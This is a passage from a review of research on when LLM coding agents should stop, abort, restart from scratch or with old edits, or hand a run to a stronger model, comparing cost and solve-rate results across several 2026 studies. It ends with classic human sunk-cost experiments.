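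Developers can measure the first two factors on ordinary runs, but measuring net repair requires hidden tests, and its value varies between models. Net repair was −0.18 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because later edits broke more patches than they repaired, and stopping raised the solve rate by 0.9 points. The repository's tests rarely passed during runs with Qwen3-Coder-30B, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, so the rule fired in few or none of those runs and saved almost nothing.

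Asking the agent whether it had finished worked badly. At the first passing self-test, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether it would submit now. It answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases, but when it answered no, 61–72% of the patches already passed the hidden tests. Letting a separate copy of the model decide when to stop, given only the issue, the patch and the test output, saved 14.0% of the cost. On the same runs, stopping after two passing self-tests saved 20.8%.

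### Looking for failing runs after 20,000 tokens

In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and scaffolding to study the decision to give up on a run that seems to be failing. The largest set consists of the Qwen3-Coder-480B runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also analysed. The two studies come from the same university and share an author, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

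The main decision point was 20,000 transcript tokens, which count each message once instead of every time the provider rereads it. Nearly all runs were still going at that point. In the largest set, 88% had already run a test and 33% had made an edit, so the agents had done much more than read the issue. Even so, a forecaster using counts from the issue text and the run so far could not tell good runs of a task from bad ones:

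| Transcript tokens | Within-task AUROC | Runs still going |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | about 0.50 | nearly all |
| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

These figures are for the largest set. In the other three sets, discrimination was also about 0.50 at 20,000 tokens and was still indistinguishable from chance at 40,000.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to rule out a weak forecaster as the explanation. They trained one model only on comparisons between successful and failed runs of the same task. It scored 0.50 on 38,447 such pairs, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.51. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the issue text and the most recent messages, and it too scored 0.50. Splitting the tasks by solve rate made no difference. A larger model given the whole prefix might do better, since Qwen3-0.6B was limited to 4,096 tokens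 at a time.

Runs of the same task eventually diverge. At the end of each run, the researchers compared the agent's edits with the human developer's patch and measured how many of the places changed in the patch had also been edited by the agent. This score had a within-task AUROC of 0.62, but no agent could calculate it for itself.

### Continuing against restarting

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether restarts help by giving each task a fixed token budget that the original run and its replacement had to share. Suppose the budget is 75,000 tokens and the original run is stopped at 20,000. The replacement, another recorded run of the same task, has 55,000 left. If it solves the task in 50,000 tokens, the restart succeeds after 70,000 tokens in total. If it needs 60,000, the restart fails when the full 75,000 have been used. Without a restart, the original run could have used all 75,000.

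They tested three policies: restarting the runs with the lowest forecasts, restarting the same share of runs at random, and always continuing. They compared each restart policy with continuing at four budgets and seven thresholds on four sets of runs, which made 224 comparisons. In 216, continuing was better on solve rate, average token use or both, and worse on neither. Seven were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the solve rate by 0.003 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per run.

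Half of those comparisons are not very informative, because their budgets were only 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. That left 10,000 or 30,000 tokens for a replacement run, and 91–100% of runs need more than that. The other 112 comparisons used budgets of 75,000 or 100,000 tokens, and continuing did better than restarting in 111 of them. With 75,000 tokens, restarting the lower-scoring half of the runs reduced the solve rate by 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points. For Qwen3.5 in SWE-agent, the solve rate fell from 28.7% to 20.7%, while average token use rose from 68,100 to 69,930.

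The earlier formula for restarts predicts this result. With within-task discrimination at 0.50, runs with low forecasts are no worse than other runs of the same task, so restarting discards 20,000 tokens of work for no gain. Under a shared budget, restarting also rules out every solution that needs between 55,000 and 75,000 tokens.

Counting transcript tokens ignores caching and the cost of rereading, so the cost gap on a real bill would be different. Continuing would still be cheaper than starting a fresh run of the same total length, because some of the continued run's steps are already paid for. The result applies to cold restarts at 20,000 tokens.

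### Choosing tasks instead of runs

In two of the four sets, the forecasts did better than random restarts, by up to 1.98 percentage points. They could do this without being able to pick out bad runs, because a rule can beat random restarts just by not restarting runs on easy tasks.

Suppose an easy task and a hard task have equal numbers of runs. Continuing solves the easy task 80% of the time, while restarting solves it 60% of the time because the new run has less budget. For the hard task, the figures are 10% and 8%. Restarting half the runs of each task lowers the average solve rate by 5.5 points. Restarting every run of the hard task and none of the easy one lowers it by 1 point. The second rule beats the first by 4.5 points without distinguishing between runs of the same task, but it is still worse than never restarting.

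Srinivasan and colleagues separate these effects exactly. For each run, let v be the gain from restarting, which is the average result of the possible replacements minus the result of continuing. Let D be the difference between the forecast-based rule and the random rule in the chance of restarting that run. The difference in solve rate between the two rules is the average of Dv over all runs. If D̄ and v̄ are the averages for a task, then

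average of Dv = average of D̄v̄ + average of (D − D̄)(v − v̄).

The first term on the right measures the choice between tasks. The second measures the choice between runs of the same task and is positive only if the rule tends to restart the runs that gain most from it. With a budget of 75,000 tokens and half the runs restarted, the results in percentage points were:

| Set of runs | Forecasts minus random | Between tasks | Within tasks |
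|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | +1.98 | +1.75 | +0.24 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | +0.77 | +0.88 | −0.11 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | −0.46 | −0.49 | +0.04 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | −0.66 | −0.70 | +0.04 |

In every set, the choice between tasks determined whether the result was positive or negative. In the last two, the forecasts directed restarts towards tasks where restarting did more damage than average. Random restarts are therefore a weak baseline, since a rule can beat them and still do worse than using no rule.

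### Is aborting only a late task filter?

An agent can also abort without retrying, which saves tokens but gives up any chance of success. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't measure this trade-off. They argue that if a forecaster at 20,000 tokens detects only that a task is hard, a filter could have screened out the same task before the run without using any tokens.

Rejecting hard tasks in advance is better than aborting them partway if the same information is available at the start. Suppose a full run uses 60,000 tokens and a solved task is worth 300,000. The agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. Attempting every task gives an average net value of 90,000 tokens per task. Rejecting the hard tasks in advance raises this to 105,000, while recognising and aborting them after 20,000 tokens gives 95,000.

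In the largest set, adding the first 20,000 tokens to the issue text raised the forecaster's pooled AUROC only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.61. Adding the agent's success rate on other runs of the same task instead raised it to 0.97, so an agent with that history should filter before starting. A new bug has no such history, so the claim that a late filter is always inferior is too strong, although the small gain in AUROC may not be worth 20,000 tokens.

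In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested pure aborting by replaying recorded runs from two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They fine-tuned small language models to estimate the chance of failure from the agent's last three actions and their output, starting at step 5. They judged the stopping rule by cost per solved task. Aborting lowers this cost only if the share of execution cost it avoids is larger than the share of successes it loses plus the cost of monitoring as a share of execution cost.

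On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna, the rule stopped 5% of the failing runs, kept 99% of the successful ones and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On part of SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more, it lowered the cost per solved task by 24%. But it also stopped 28% of the successful runs, although the researchers had set the threshold to stop at most 5% of them in the calibration data. Based on the reported figures, it saved about $11 out of $23 and lost 40 of 144 solutions, which is about 27 cents saved per lost solution. Cost per solved task is a sensible measure only if a developer can replace a lost solution by solving another task.

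Monitoring can also cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 ranked the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified better than any other forecaster in the study. Aborting runs based on its judgments saved 16% of the execution cost, but the judgments cost 45% as much as the original runs.

Liang and colleagues had only one run of each task by each agent, so they couldn't test whether their forecasters could tell good runs from bad runs of the same task. The forecasters may have recognised hard tasks, bad runs or both. The savings from pure aborting don't depend on which, but if the forecasters mainly recognised hard tasks, a filter that read only the issue might have made the same savings sooner. Liang and colleagues didn't test such a filter.

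When other tasks are waiting and their difficulty is known, choosing tasks well helps more than aborting runs. In the simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a policy that only aborted runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks by expected success per token, and it did no better than taking the tasks in turn. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, adding even a perfect alarm to the task-choosing policy didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. A likely reason is that a policy with a small budget attempts mostly easy tasks, so few of its runs need aborting.

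Run length is not a good reason to abort either. Yang and colleagues replayed runs with a cap at the 75th percentile of run length. The cap saved 13–21% of the cost but lowered the solve rate by 8–16 points. Such a cap ends about a quarter of runs, so the drop implies that roughly a third to two thirds of those would have succeeded. Submitting the current patch at the cap reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points. These figures predate the correction for staged edits.

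### What a passing test can and cannot tell

Both studies suggest that the length of a run is poor evidence of failure. When one run of a task succeeded and another failed, Yang and colleagues found that the successful run was more expensive in 36–58% of pairs, depending on the tasks. They worked independently of the university group behind the other study and used different models. But they didn't measure how well successful and failed runs of the same task can be told apart at a fixed early point, so they haven't repeated the main test.

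The two kinds of rule also use different evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues made their forecasts at fixed token counts, when a run might have tested only the original code. The twice-passed rule cannot trigger until a test passes on an edited patch, which may happen early, late or never.

A run's first passing self-test on an edited patch is good evidence that further work won't change the outcome, but much weaker evidence of what the outcome will be. In the design set, before the correction for staged edits, 414 runs had such a pass. The patch was already right and stayed right to the end in 278 of them, was wrong both then and at the end in 122, and changed between right and wrong in the other 14.

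The rule can save money on those 122 failing runs without identifying them as failures, because the decision to submit requires only evidence that more work is unlikely to help. Aborting or restarting them would require evidence that they were failing, but a passing test suggests that they were succeeding.

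## Live trials of stopping, restarting and handing over

The formulas so far have treated a, the payoff for aborting, as given, but it depends on what happens to the task afterwards. The agent can report failure and leave the bug to a person, start over from scratch, start over with its old edits available, or pass the task to a stronger model. If all four are possible, the agent should pick the most valuable one, so a is the largest of the four values.

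An alternative that ends in a submitted patch is worth

m(R + L) − L − C,

where m is the chance that this patch will be right and C is the cost of the compute it still needs. Reporting failure is worth 0 in the running example, or more if a person can take over cheaply.

These values change during a run. Suppose an agent has edited nothing after 5 steps, and after 30 steps it has a half-working patch but has found the task harder than it looked. Each step costs 0.01, or 0.02 with the stronger model.

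| Alternative | After 5 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Report failure | 0 | 0 |
| Cold restart | m = 0.75, 40 steps: 0.10 | m = 0.65, 40 steps: −0.10 |
| Restart with the edits | No edits yet: 0.10 | m = 0.70, 15 steps: 0.25 |
| Hand over | m = 0.90, 30 steps: 0.20 | m = 0.80, 25 steps: 0.10 |

Here a rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and the best alternative changes from handing over to restarting with the edits. With 10 steps left in the current run, the finish-or-quit cutoff is 0.675, compared with 0.55 when a is 0. An agent with a solve probability of 0.6 should therefore finish if its only alternative is to report failure, but should stop if it can restart with its edits.

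Handing over gets more expensive as the conversation grows, since the stronger model can't use the weaker model's cache. At the GPT-6 Astra prices given earlier, processing and caching a history of 120,000 tokens costs $1.50 before the new model has done any work.

Measuring what a handover or a restart with the edits is worth takes new runs, as does testing advice to the agent.

### A controller that could abandon the run

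In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) tested whether a cheap model can save money by supervising an expensive one. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked at a command line on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The supervisor, or controller, was Jev 1.13, a decision model that reads a description of a situation and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options. Each decision cost about $0.00008.

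The program called the controller after two failed commands in a row, when a command or its output repeated, at every tenth step, and when the agent tried to finish. The controller could accept a request to finish or prompt the agent to verify its work. At the other points, it could let the agent continue, prompt it to gather more information or try another approach, or abandon the run. The prompts were fixed, general messages with no hints about the task.

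Vats compared Jev with four other arrangements: no controller, a few simple rules, the small language model Claude Haiku 5.5, and a placebo. The placebo intervened at the same kinds of moments as Jev but chose its actions at random, in the same proportions as Jev had in earlier development runs. The agent attempted each of 21 tasks three times under each arrangement, for a total of 315 runs.

| Controller | Runs passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to verify, per attempt | Cost relative to no controller |
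|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | none | 1.00 |
| Rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Haiku | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The last column is Vats's main measure. It is the geometric mean of the cost ratios for each task, so a 2-cent task counts as much as a 95-cent one. By this measure, Jev raised the cost by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 36%). The total bill rose by 16%. Jev's own fees were only 0.11% of the spending with Jev. The rest of the increase came from Sonnet taking more steps, 16.0 per attempt instead of 13.3.

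Jev's probabilities explain part of this. In runs without a controller, the agent made 53 requests to finish. Vats asked Jev about these requests without acting on the answers. The agent had passed in 87% of those runs, but Jev's average probability that the work was complete was 0.50. Jev chose to verify in 29 cases, and the work was already right in 23 of them. It ranked the requests fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78, though this figure pools all tasks and may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

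Correcting the same forecasts would have changed the decisions. The runs that Jev doubted passed 79% of the time, and the others passed 96% of the time. Both rates are well above the running example's cutoff of 0.5, so an agent using them as its probabilities would have submitted every time. Vats suggests taking the agent's usual success rate into account when setting the threshold, but did not test this.

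Requests to verify account for less than half of the extra spending. Sonnet spent an additional 2.9 cents per attempt, 1.1 cents of it after the first such request. Jev's advice to investigate or change approach may explain the rest, since Jev gave it at 30 of 92 decisions about progress, but the trial didn't vary that advice separately.

No controller ever chose to abandon a run, the one option designed to save money. To prevent rash decisions, Vats had added a guard that let a controller abandon a run only after 24 of the 60 permitted steps, and only if at least three commands had failed in a row or the program had detected repetition at least twice. The guard would have replaced any other decision to abandon with advice to change approach, but it was never triggered. The placebo could not abandon runs because Jev hadn't done so in development. Jev's probability of abandoning predicted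 failure with an AUROC of only 0.55, so a lower threshold would probably have stopped many good runs along with the bad ones.

Stopping early could have saved money, because two tasks that no run solved under any controller took about a third of the spending in the runs without a controller. The task make-doom-for-mips alone took a quarter, and all 15 attempts at it hit a time limit or the $1 spending cap. But high spending and repeated failure don't prove that a task is hopeless. Without a controller, the agent failed install-windows-3.11 three times at about 50 cents an attempt. It had passed the same task twice while Vats was calibrating the trial, and it passed all three attempts with Jev.

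The cost result is fairly solid for such a small trial. Jev was more expensive on 15 of the 21 tasks, and the cost ratio stays between 1.16 and 1.25 when any one task is left out. The equal pass rates are much weaker evidence. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −11.1 to +12.7 percentage points, and the agent almost always passed 14 of the tasks, which left little room for a controller to help. The placebo also sent fewer requests to verify than Jev did, so the gap between them may partly come from the number of messages rather than their timing.

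### Stopping to save energy

Some agents run on the user's own computer, where tokens aren't billed but each step drains the battery, generates heat and makes the user wait. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) measured a coding run of about ten minutes and more than 30 model calls on an Apple laptop. The graphics processor's power draw repeatedly jumped above 40 watts, and its temperature reached nearly 95°C. Even a constant 40 watts for ten minutes would use less than 7 watt-hours, which costs a fraction of a cent at household prices. The case for stopping early is therefore much stronger when the battery is low than when the laptop is plugged in.

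Their forecaster uses numbers that the model produces anyway: the probabilities of the ten least likely tokens in each step, the length of the output, and how much of the previous step the new one repeats. A set of decision trees estimates the chance of success from these numbers. The program checks each run once, after a step chosen in advance, and the check uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stopping rule cut wasted energy by 15–20% on difficult question-answering and coding tasks, and it stopped fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

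Wasted energy here means energy spent on failed runs, so the percentage overstates the effect on the battery. If failed runs use 60% of all energy, the saving is roughly a tenth of the total. Pham and colleagues also count the energy used by the forecaster and by wrongly stopped runs as waste. This makes their measure stricter than counting tokens saved, but it still leaves out the value of the answers that the wrongly stopped runs would have produced.

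Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, later compared an adapted version of this forecaster with their own monitor, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. They trained the monitor to predict both the final outcome and how many of the relevant hidden tests the current patch would pass. On SWE-bench Verified runs by Qwen3.6-27B, they set each method to stop about 5% of the successful runs:

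| Method | Failing runs stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 30.5% | 20.4% |
| Adapted AgentStop | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Number of steps only | 19.8% | 11.4% |

Token probabilities added little to a plain count of steps in this test. The monitor did better, but 16 of the 67 runs it stopped, out of 500, would have succeeded. It saved tokens equal to about 102 full runs, or six runs for each lost solution. Without the monitor, the agent uses 1.5 runs per solution, so a developer with many similar tasks could use the savings to solve more of them, while a developer with only one task would be giving up a solution to save a few runs' worth of tokens.

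Wang and colleagues calculated these savings by replaying completed runs, and they set the thresholds on the same runs they used for evaluation. The results were nearly the same in a check that used separate runs for setting the thresholds and for evaluation.

### Early acceptances and early give-ups

Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, used an agent's past work to decide when to stop. They collected its successful solutions to 207 older tasks and had a language model summarise each one. For a new issue, the program finds the most similar old issue and gives its summary to the agent. The model then rates its confidence in the current patch from 0 to 100 after each edit and each test, and the agent submits the patch if the rating exceeds 90.

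Some agents write several patches for an issue and choose among them at the end. These agents stop writing patches when a finished patch scores above 90, because no more are needed, or below 40, because the issue is probably too hard and more patches would be a waste. Even when they give up on a hard issue, they submit one of the patches they have instead of declining the task.

Across three agents and two language models, the method cut costs by 19% to 55%, and by 32% on average. The solve rate fell by 0.2 percentage points in one of the six combinations and stayed the same or rose in the others. The largest saving was for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of stages, and its solve rate rose from 33.2% to 41.0%. Stopping early can't explain an improvement of that size, which probably comes from the summaries of old solutions.

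Guo and colleagues separated the two ingredients for one combination, Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini:

| Version of Trae Agent | Change in cost | Change in solve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Old solutions and early stopping | −28.2% | 0.0 |
| Old solutions only | +3.1% | +0.4 |
| Early stopping only | −58.9% | −10.4 |

With this agent, all of the saving came from stopping, and keeping the solve rate up required the old solutions. Stopping early without them saved about $50 more over 500 tasks but lost 52 solutions, a saving of about a dollar per lost solution.

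When Guo and colleagues tuned the two thresholds on 100 other tasks, giving up early saved more money than accepting early. Using only the give-up threshold of 40 cut the cost by 19%, from $34.80 to $28.20. Using only the acceptance threshold of 90 cut it by 10%, to $31.20. The agent solved 28% of the tasks in both cases, the same as without stopping. Raising the give-up threshold to 50 reduced the solve rate to 24%, and lowering the acceptance threshold to 85 reduced it to 25%.

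Giving up saved twice as much as accepting early on those tasks, but the agent failed most of them. It solved 66% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and fewer issues there were hopeless. The agent normally writes three patches per issue. With the method, it averaged 2.1 for the issues it solved and 2.3 for the ones it didn't, so early stopping removed more patches from the solved issues.

These averages don't fit the reported rate of early stopping, which was 12.4% of issues for this combination. Stopping early can save at most two of three patches, so an average of 2.1 means the agent stopped early on at least 45% of the solved issues. The reported rate must leave out many early stops.

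Another agent, mini-SWE-agent, writes a single patch and has no give-up threshold, so whenever it stops early, it accepts the patch. Its cost fell by 19% with both models. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the number of model calls fell from 79.5 to 68.7 on issues it didn't solve, but only from 61.7 to 58.9 on issues it solved. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the method avoids long struggles with difficult issues. But because the agent stops early only when it is confident, some of the saving may come from submitting wrong patches sooner. In those cases, a user who loses L from a wrong patch still loses L, but spends less on compute.

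The confidence scores were too high, whereas Jev's were too low. Depending on the agent and model, patches with scores between 80 and 90 passed 37% to 52% of the time, and patches above 90 passed 64% to 93% of the time. The inflated scores did little harm because patches with higher scores still passed more often, and Guo and colleagues had chosen the thresholds by testing them on other tasks. In Vats's trial, the ranking was similarly useful, but the controller took the option with the highest stated probability, and this raised the cost.

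### Restarting, cold or with the old edits

Programs that make random choices sometimes benefit from restarts. Let T be the number of steps a run needs to solve the task, and F(t) the chance that it needs no more than t. Suppose the agent recognises a solution when it finds one, and every run is independent of the others. If it restarts whenever t steps have passed without success, the expected number of steps until it succeeds is

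E[min(T, t)] / F(t).

The numerator is the average length of an attempt, and the agent needs 1/F(t) attempts on average. Whether restarts help depends on how the running times vary:

| Steps a run needs | Average without restarts | Restart after | Average with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 500, equally likely | 255 | 10 | 20 |
| Same 0.05 chance of success at every step | 20 | Any number | 20 |
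| Spread evenly between 30 and 50 | 40 | 40 | 75 |

Restarts help in the first row because a run that has lasted more than 10 steps will last 500. Running times like these, where a few extremely long runs dominate the average, are called heavy-tailed. In the last row, a run that has lasted 40 steps is nearly finished, and restarting it throws that progress away.

*Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) studies when to restart an algorithm that always gives a right answer but takes a random amount of time. It proves that if the distribution of running times is known, the best plan is to restart after the same number of steps every time. If the distribution isn't known, attempts of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 steps and so on, in a fixed pattern, take longer than the best plan by at most a logarithmic factor.

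A coding agent meets few of the conditions for these results. It cannot tell when it has succeeded because the tests are hidden, and when one run of a task fails, other runs of it tend to fail too. Every fresh run must also read the code again, so very short attempts are useless. In the replays of recorded runs, cold restarts did worse than continuing, which fits the last row of the table better than the first.

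Wang and colleagues tested restarts with new runs. Their monitor raises no alarms during the first 20 of the 100 permitted steps. When it does raise one, the same model starts a new run with the original code and no memory of the earlier conversation. The model also gets a command that can display, apply or remove the edits from the stopped run, along with a note that these edits may be wrong and that it should reproduce the bug before trying them.

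The test used five runs of each of 100 tasks. With the monitor set to stop about 25% of successful runs by Qwen3.6-27B, it stopped 194 of the 500. Of these, 80 would have succeeded and 114 would have failed. The reported percentages give the following counts:

| After the alarm | Successes lost, of 80 | Failures repaired, of 114 | Overall solve rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 66.6% | 0 |
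| Cold restart | 22 | 23 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with the edits | 7 | 33 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

The cold restart solved 81 of the 194 stopped tasks, while continuing would have solved 80. If the alarms had picked out runs that were going worse than usual for their task, fresh runs should have done clearly better. The alarms seem to have found mostly hard tasks, which agrees with the poor within-task forecasts in the earlier studies. The weaker model Qwen3.5-9B may be different, since cold restarts raised its solve rate by 2.6 points when the monitor was set to stop about 10% of its successful runs.

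Restarting with the old edits solved 106 of the 194 tasks, 25 more than the cold restart. Of that net gain, 15 tasks came from runs that would have succeeded if they had not been stopped, and 10 from runs that would have failed. The edits therefore helped most in runs that should never have been stopped, but a failing run can also contain work worth keeping.

Part of the advantage has other explanations. After the alarm, the program lets the original run continue to its next edit and then until five steps pass without another one, so the kept work includes work done after the supposed stop. When Wang and colleagues cut the run at the alarm, the share of successes lost at the 25% setting rose from 8.8% to 18.8%. At the stricter 10% setting, the earlier cut made little difference, with a gain of 3.0 points compared with 3.2. The note may also help by telling the agent to reproduce the bug,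 and agents in cold restarts didn't receive it.

The gain of 5.2 percentage points takes 43.8% more tokens, or about 8.4 full runs for each additional solution. The same calculation gives 9.5 runs for the 10% setting, although Wang and colleagues call it more efficient. A developer with other solvable tasks waiting would do better to use the tokens on those. Restarting with the edits makes sense for a bug that has to be fixed and is worth many runs.

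The advantage over a cold restart was statistically significant at both settings for Qwen3.6-27B, but not for the other two models. It was also significant when Wang and colleagues pooled all three models. Their tests treat the 500 runs as independent, but the runs come from only 100 tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger than they report.

They also reproduced SWE-PRM, in which a stronger model reads the run and gives the agent feedback without stopping it. SWE-PRM raised Qwen3.5-9B's solve rate by 4.2 points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2, and neither change was quite significant. Together with Vats's results, this suggests that unsolicited advice is less useful to an agent that is already fairly good.

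### Handing the run to a stronger model

*ATROPOS* (Kim and Yoo, 2026) started with a weaker model and switched to a stronger one if failure seemed likely. Its models used tools over many steps, whereas Shaikh's handed over in the middle of a single answer. Each agent worked on the same bug in 5 or 10 parallel runs. Halfway through the permitted steps, a neural network used a graph of all the tool calls so far to predict whether the group of runs would succeed. If it predicted failure, the stronger model continued from the histories of the unfinished runs.

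Two of the three agents, AutoFL and AutoCodeRover, only had to locate the faulty code and chose their answer by majority vote. The third, RepairAgent, wrote patches, and a bug counted as solved if at least one run produced a plausible patch. The last column in the table below adds a comparison that Kim and Yoo don't make, the expected number of bugs solved if a developer assigned each bug at random to one of the two models from the start, in proportions that make the total cost the same as handing over.

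| Agent and models | Weaker model only | Handover at midpoint | Stronger model only | Random assignment at the handover's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFL, Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o | 120 for $3 | 171 for $69 | 230 for $289 | 146 |
| AutoCodeRover, Mixtral to GPT-4 | 111 for $130 | 160 for $442 | 206 for $531 | 185 |
| RepairAgent, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 117 for $323 | 146 for $1,617 | 185 for $2,498 | 157 |

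For AutoFL, handing over achieved 74% of the stronger model's successes at 24% of its cost and clearly beat random assignment. For the other two agents, random assignment would have solved more bugs for the same money. The figures for RepairAgent with GPT-4o are estimates, because Kim and Yoo could afford only one run per bug and extrapolated to ten.

Kim and Yoo attribute AutoCodeRover's poor result to the speed of GPT-4, which often finds the fault within a few steps. Running the weaker model for the first half then adds cost without shortening the rest of the run. In the formula for a, C is about as large after the handover as it would have been at the start, so the money spent on Mixtral bought little except a forecast. With AutoFL, the weaker model cost less than 1% as much as the stronger one, so finding out which bugs it could handle cost almost nothing.

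The abstract gives a conversion rate of up to 27.57% for runs predicted to fail. This figure comes from a procedure in which the weaker model completes one run and, if the prediction is failure, the stronger model does all ten runs from the beginning. It doesn't measure handovers at the midpoint. It also appears to be a share of all 428 bugs rather than of the predicted failures, since 118 out of 428 is 27.57%. Handovers at the midpoint gave the three agents a net gain of between 13% and 17% of the bugs that the weaker model had failed to solve.

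The headline accuracy of 85% at the midpoint is for AutoCodeRover running on GPT-4, but the runs handed over were Mixtral's. All the models are several generations old. Whether a handover is worth the money depends on the price gap between weak and strong models, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Which comparisons isolate stopping

The savings reported in these trials cannot be compared directly, because each trial uses its own baseline and counts costs and wrongly stopped runs differently.

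| Trial | Baseline | Cost measure | Successful runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats | No controller, rules, a small model and a placebo | Dollars for model calls | None, since no controller abandoned a run |
| Pham and colleagues | The same runs, completed | Energy of failed and wrongly stopped runs | Under 5%, all lost |
| Guo and colleagues | The same agent without the method | Dollars for model calls | No separate count |
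| Wang and colleagues, restarts | Completed runs and cold restarts | Tokens | About 24%, most of them solved again |
| Kim and Yoo | Each model working alone | Dollars for model calls | Few, and the stronger model solved most of these |

Pham and colleagues measured the effect of stopping alone, as did Wang and colleagues in the half of their study without restarts. Both studies compared each stopped run with the same run carried to completion. In the work of Guo and colleagues, a version of Trae Agent with old solutions but no early stopping allows a similar comparison, but only for one combination of agent and model. Their overall range of 19% to 55% combines the effect of stopping with the help from old solutions.

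The other trials measured different effects. Vats measured the effect of advice, because the option to stop went unused. The restart trial measured how much old edits add to a fresh attempt, separately from the effect of the extra steps and the note. Kim and Yoo varied the model and the prediction together, so to find out how much the prediction contributes, they would have to hand over the same number of randomly chosen runs at the midpoint.

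The harm from a false abort also differs between trials, because it depends on what happens after the agent stops. When nothing follows, as in *AgentStop*, every false abort loses a solution. In the restart trial, a cold restart lost 22 of the 80 wrongly stopped runs, and a restart with the edits lost only 7. A monitor that stops a quarter of all good runs would therefore be useless for the laptop, but it is tolerable when the next attempt can recover most of the work.

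## Sunk-cost experiments on people and language models

In Vats's trial, no controller abandoned a run, and the models in *BAGEN* kept calling most doomed runs feasible after using more than half of the budget. People also persist with failing projects, and psychologists often attribute this to the money and effort already invested. Language models learn from human writing, so a coding agent might have the same tendency.

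*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) defines the sunk-cost effect as a greater tendency to continue something after investing money, effort or time in it. Past spending is the same whether an agent finishes or quits, so it should not affect that choice. An agent makes an error if it would quit a run after spending $1 but continue a run with the same prospects after spending $10.

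In repeated decisions, the sunk-cost error is called escalation of commitment. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes a cycle in which people who suffer a setback try to recover their losses by committing more to the same plan. A coding agent can quit after any step, so even a slight bias could affect dozens of decisions in one run.

### Responsibility for a failing investment

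*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the founding experiment, in which 240 business students played an executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that a predecessor had made this choice. All the students then saw how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

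The division that got the first investment had either recovered or kept declining. Students gave it the most new money, on average about 65% of the $20 million, when they had chosen it themselves and it had kept declining.

The first investment was $10 million in every version, so the experiment tests the effect of responsibility, not the amount spent. Students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, and having to justify the choice in writing may have strengthened that view. Five bad years may not have changed their minds completely. Students who took over from a predecessor had no such opinion to revise.

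Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, gave a Polish translation of the case to 425 people and analysed 365 of the responses, leaving out the written justification. Participants invested more in divisions that had done well, and who had made the first choice made no measurable difference. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this failed replication and one with a mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered replication, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance.

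### Theatre tickets, ski trips and television dinners

Arkes and Blumer varied the amount people had paid. In their field study, they randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater either the full $15 or a lower price. They excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted how many tickets the others used.

| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
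|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Once people had their tickets, the price should not have affected how often they went. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than either discount group, but the difference was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test. A $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 discount, although it left people with a much smaller sunk cost. In the second half of the season, the groups did not differ significantly.

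A questionnaire asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. The $100 trip was chosen by 33 of 61 students. This is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because nearly the same share, 44 of 86, chose the more expensive trip in another version, where they had won a free trip to either destination. Many people may assume that a more expensive trip is better.

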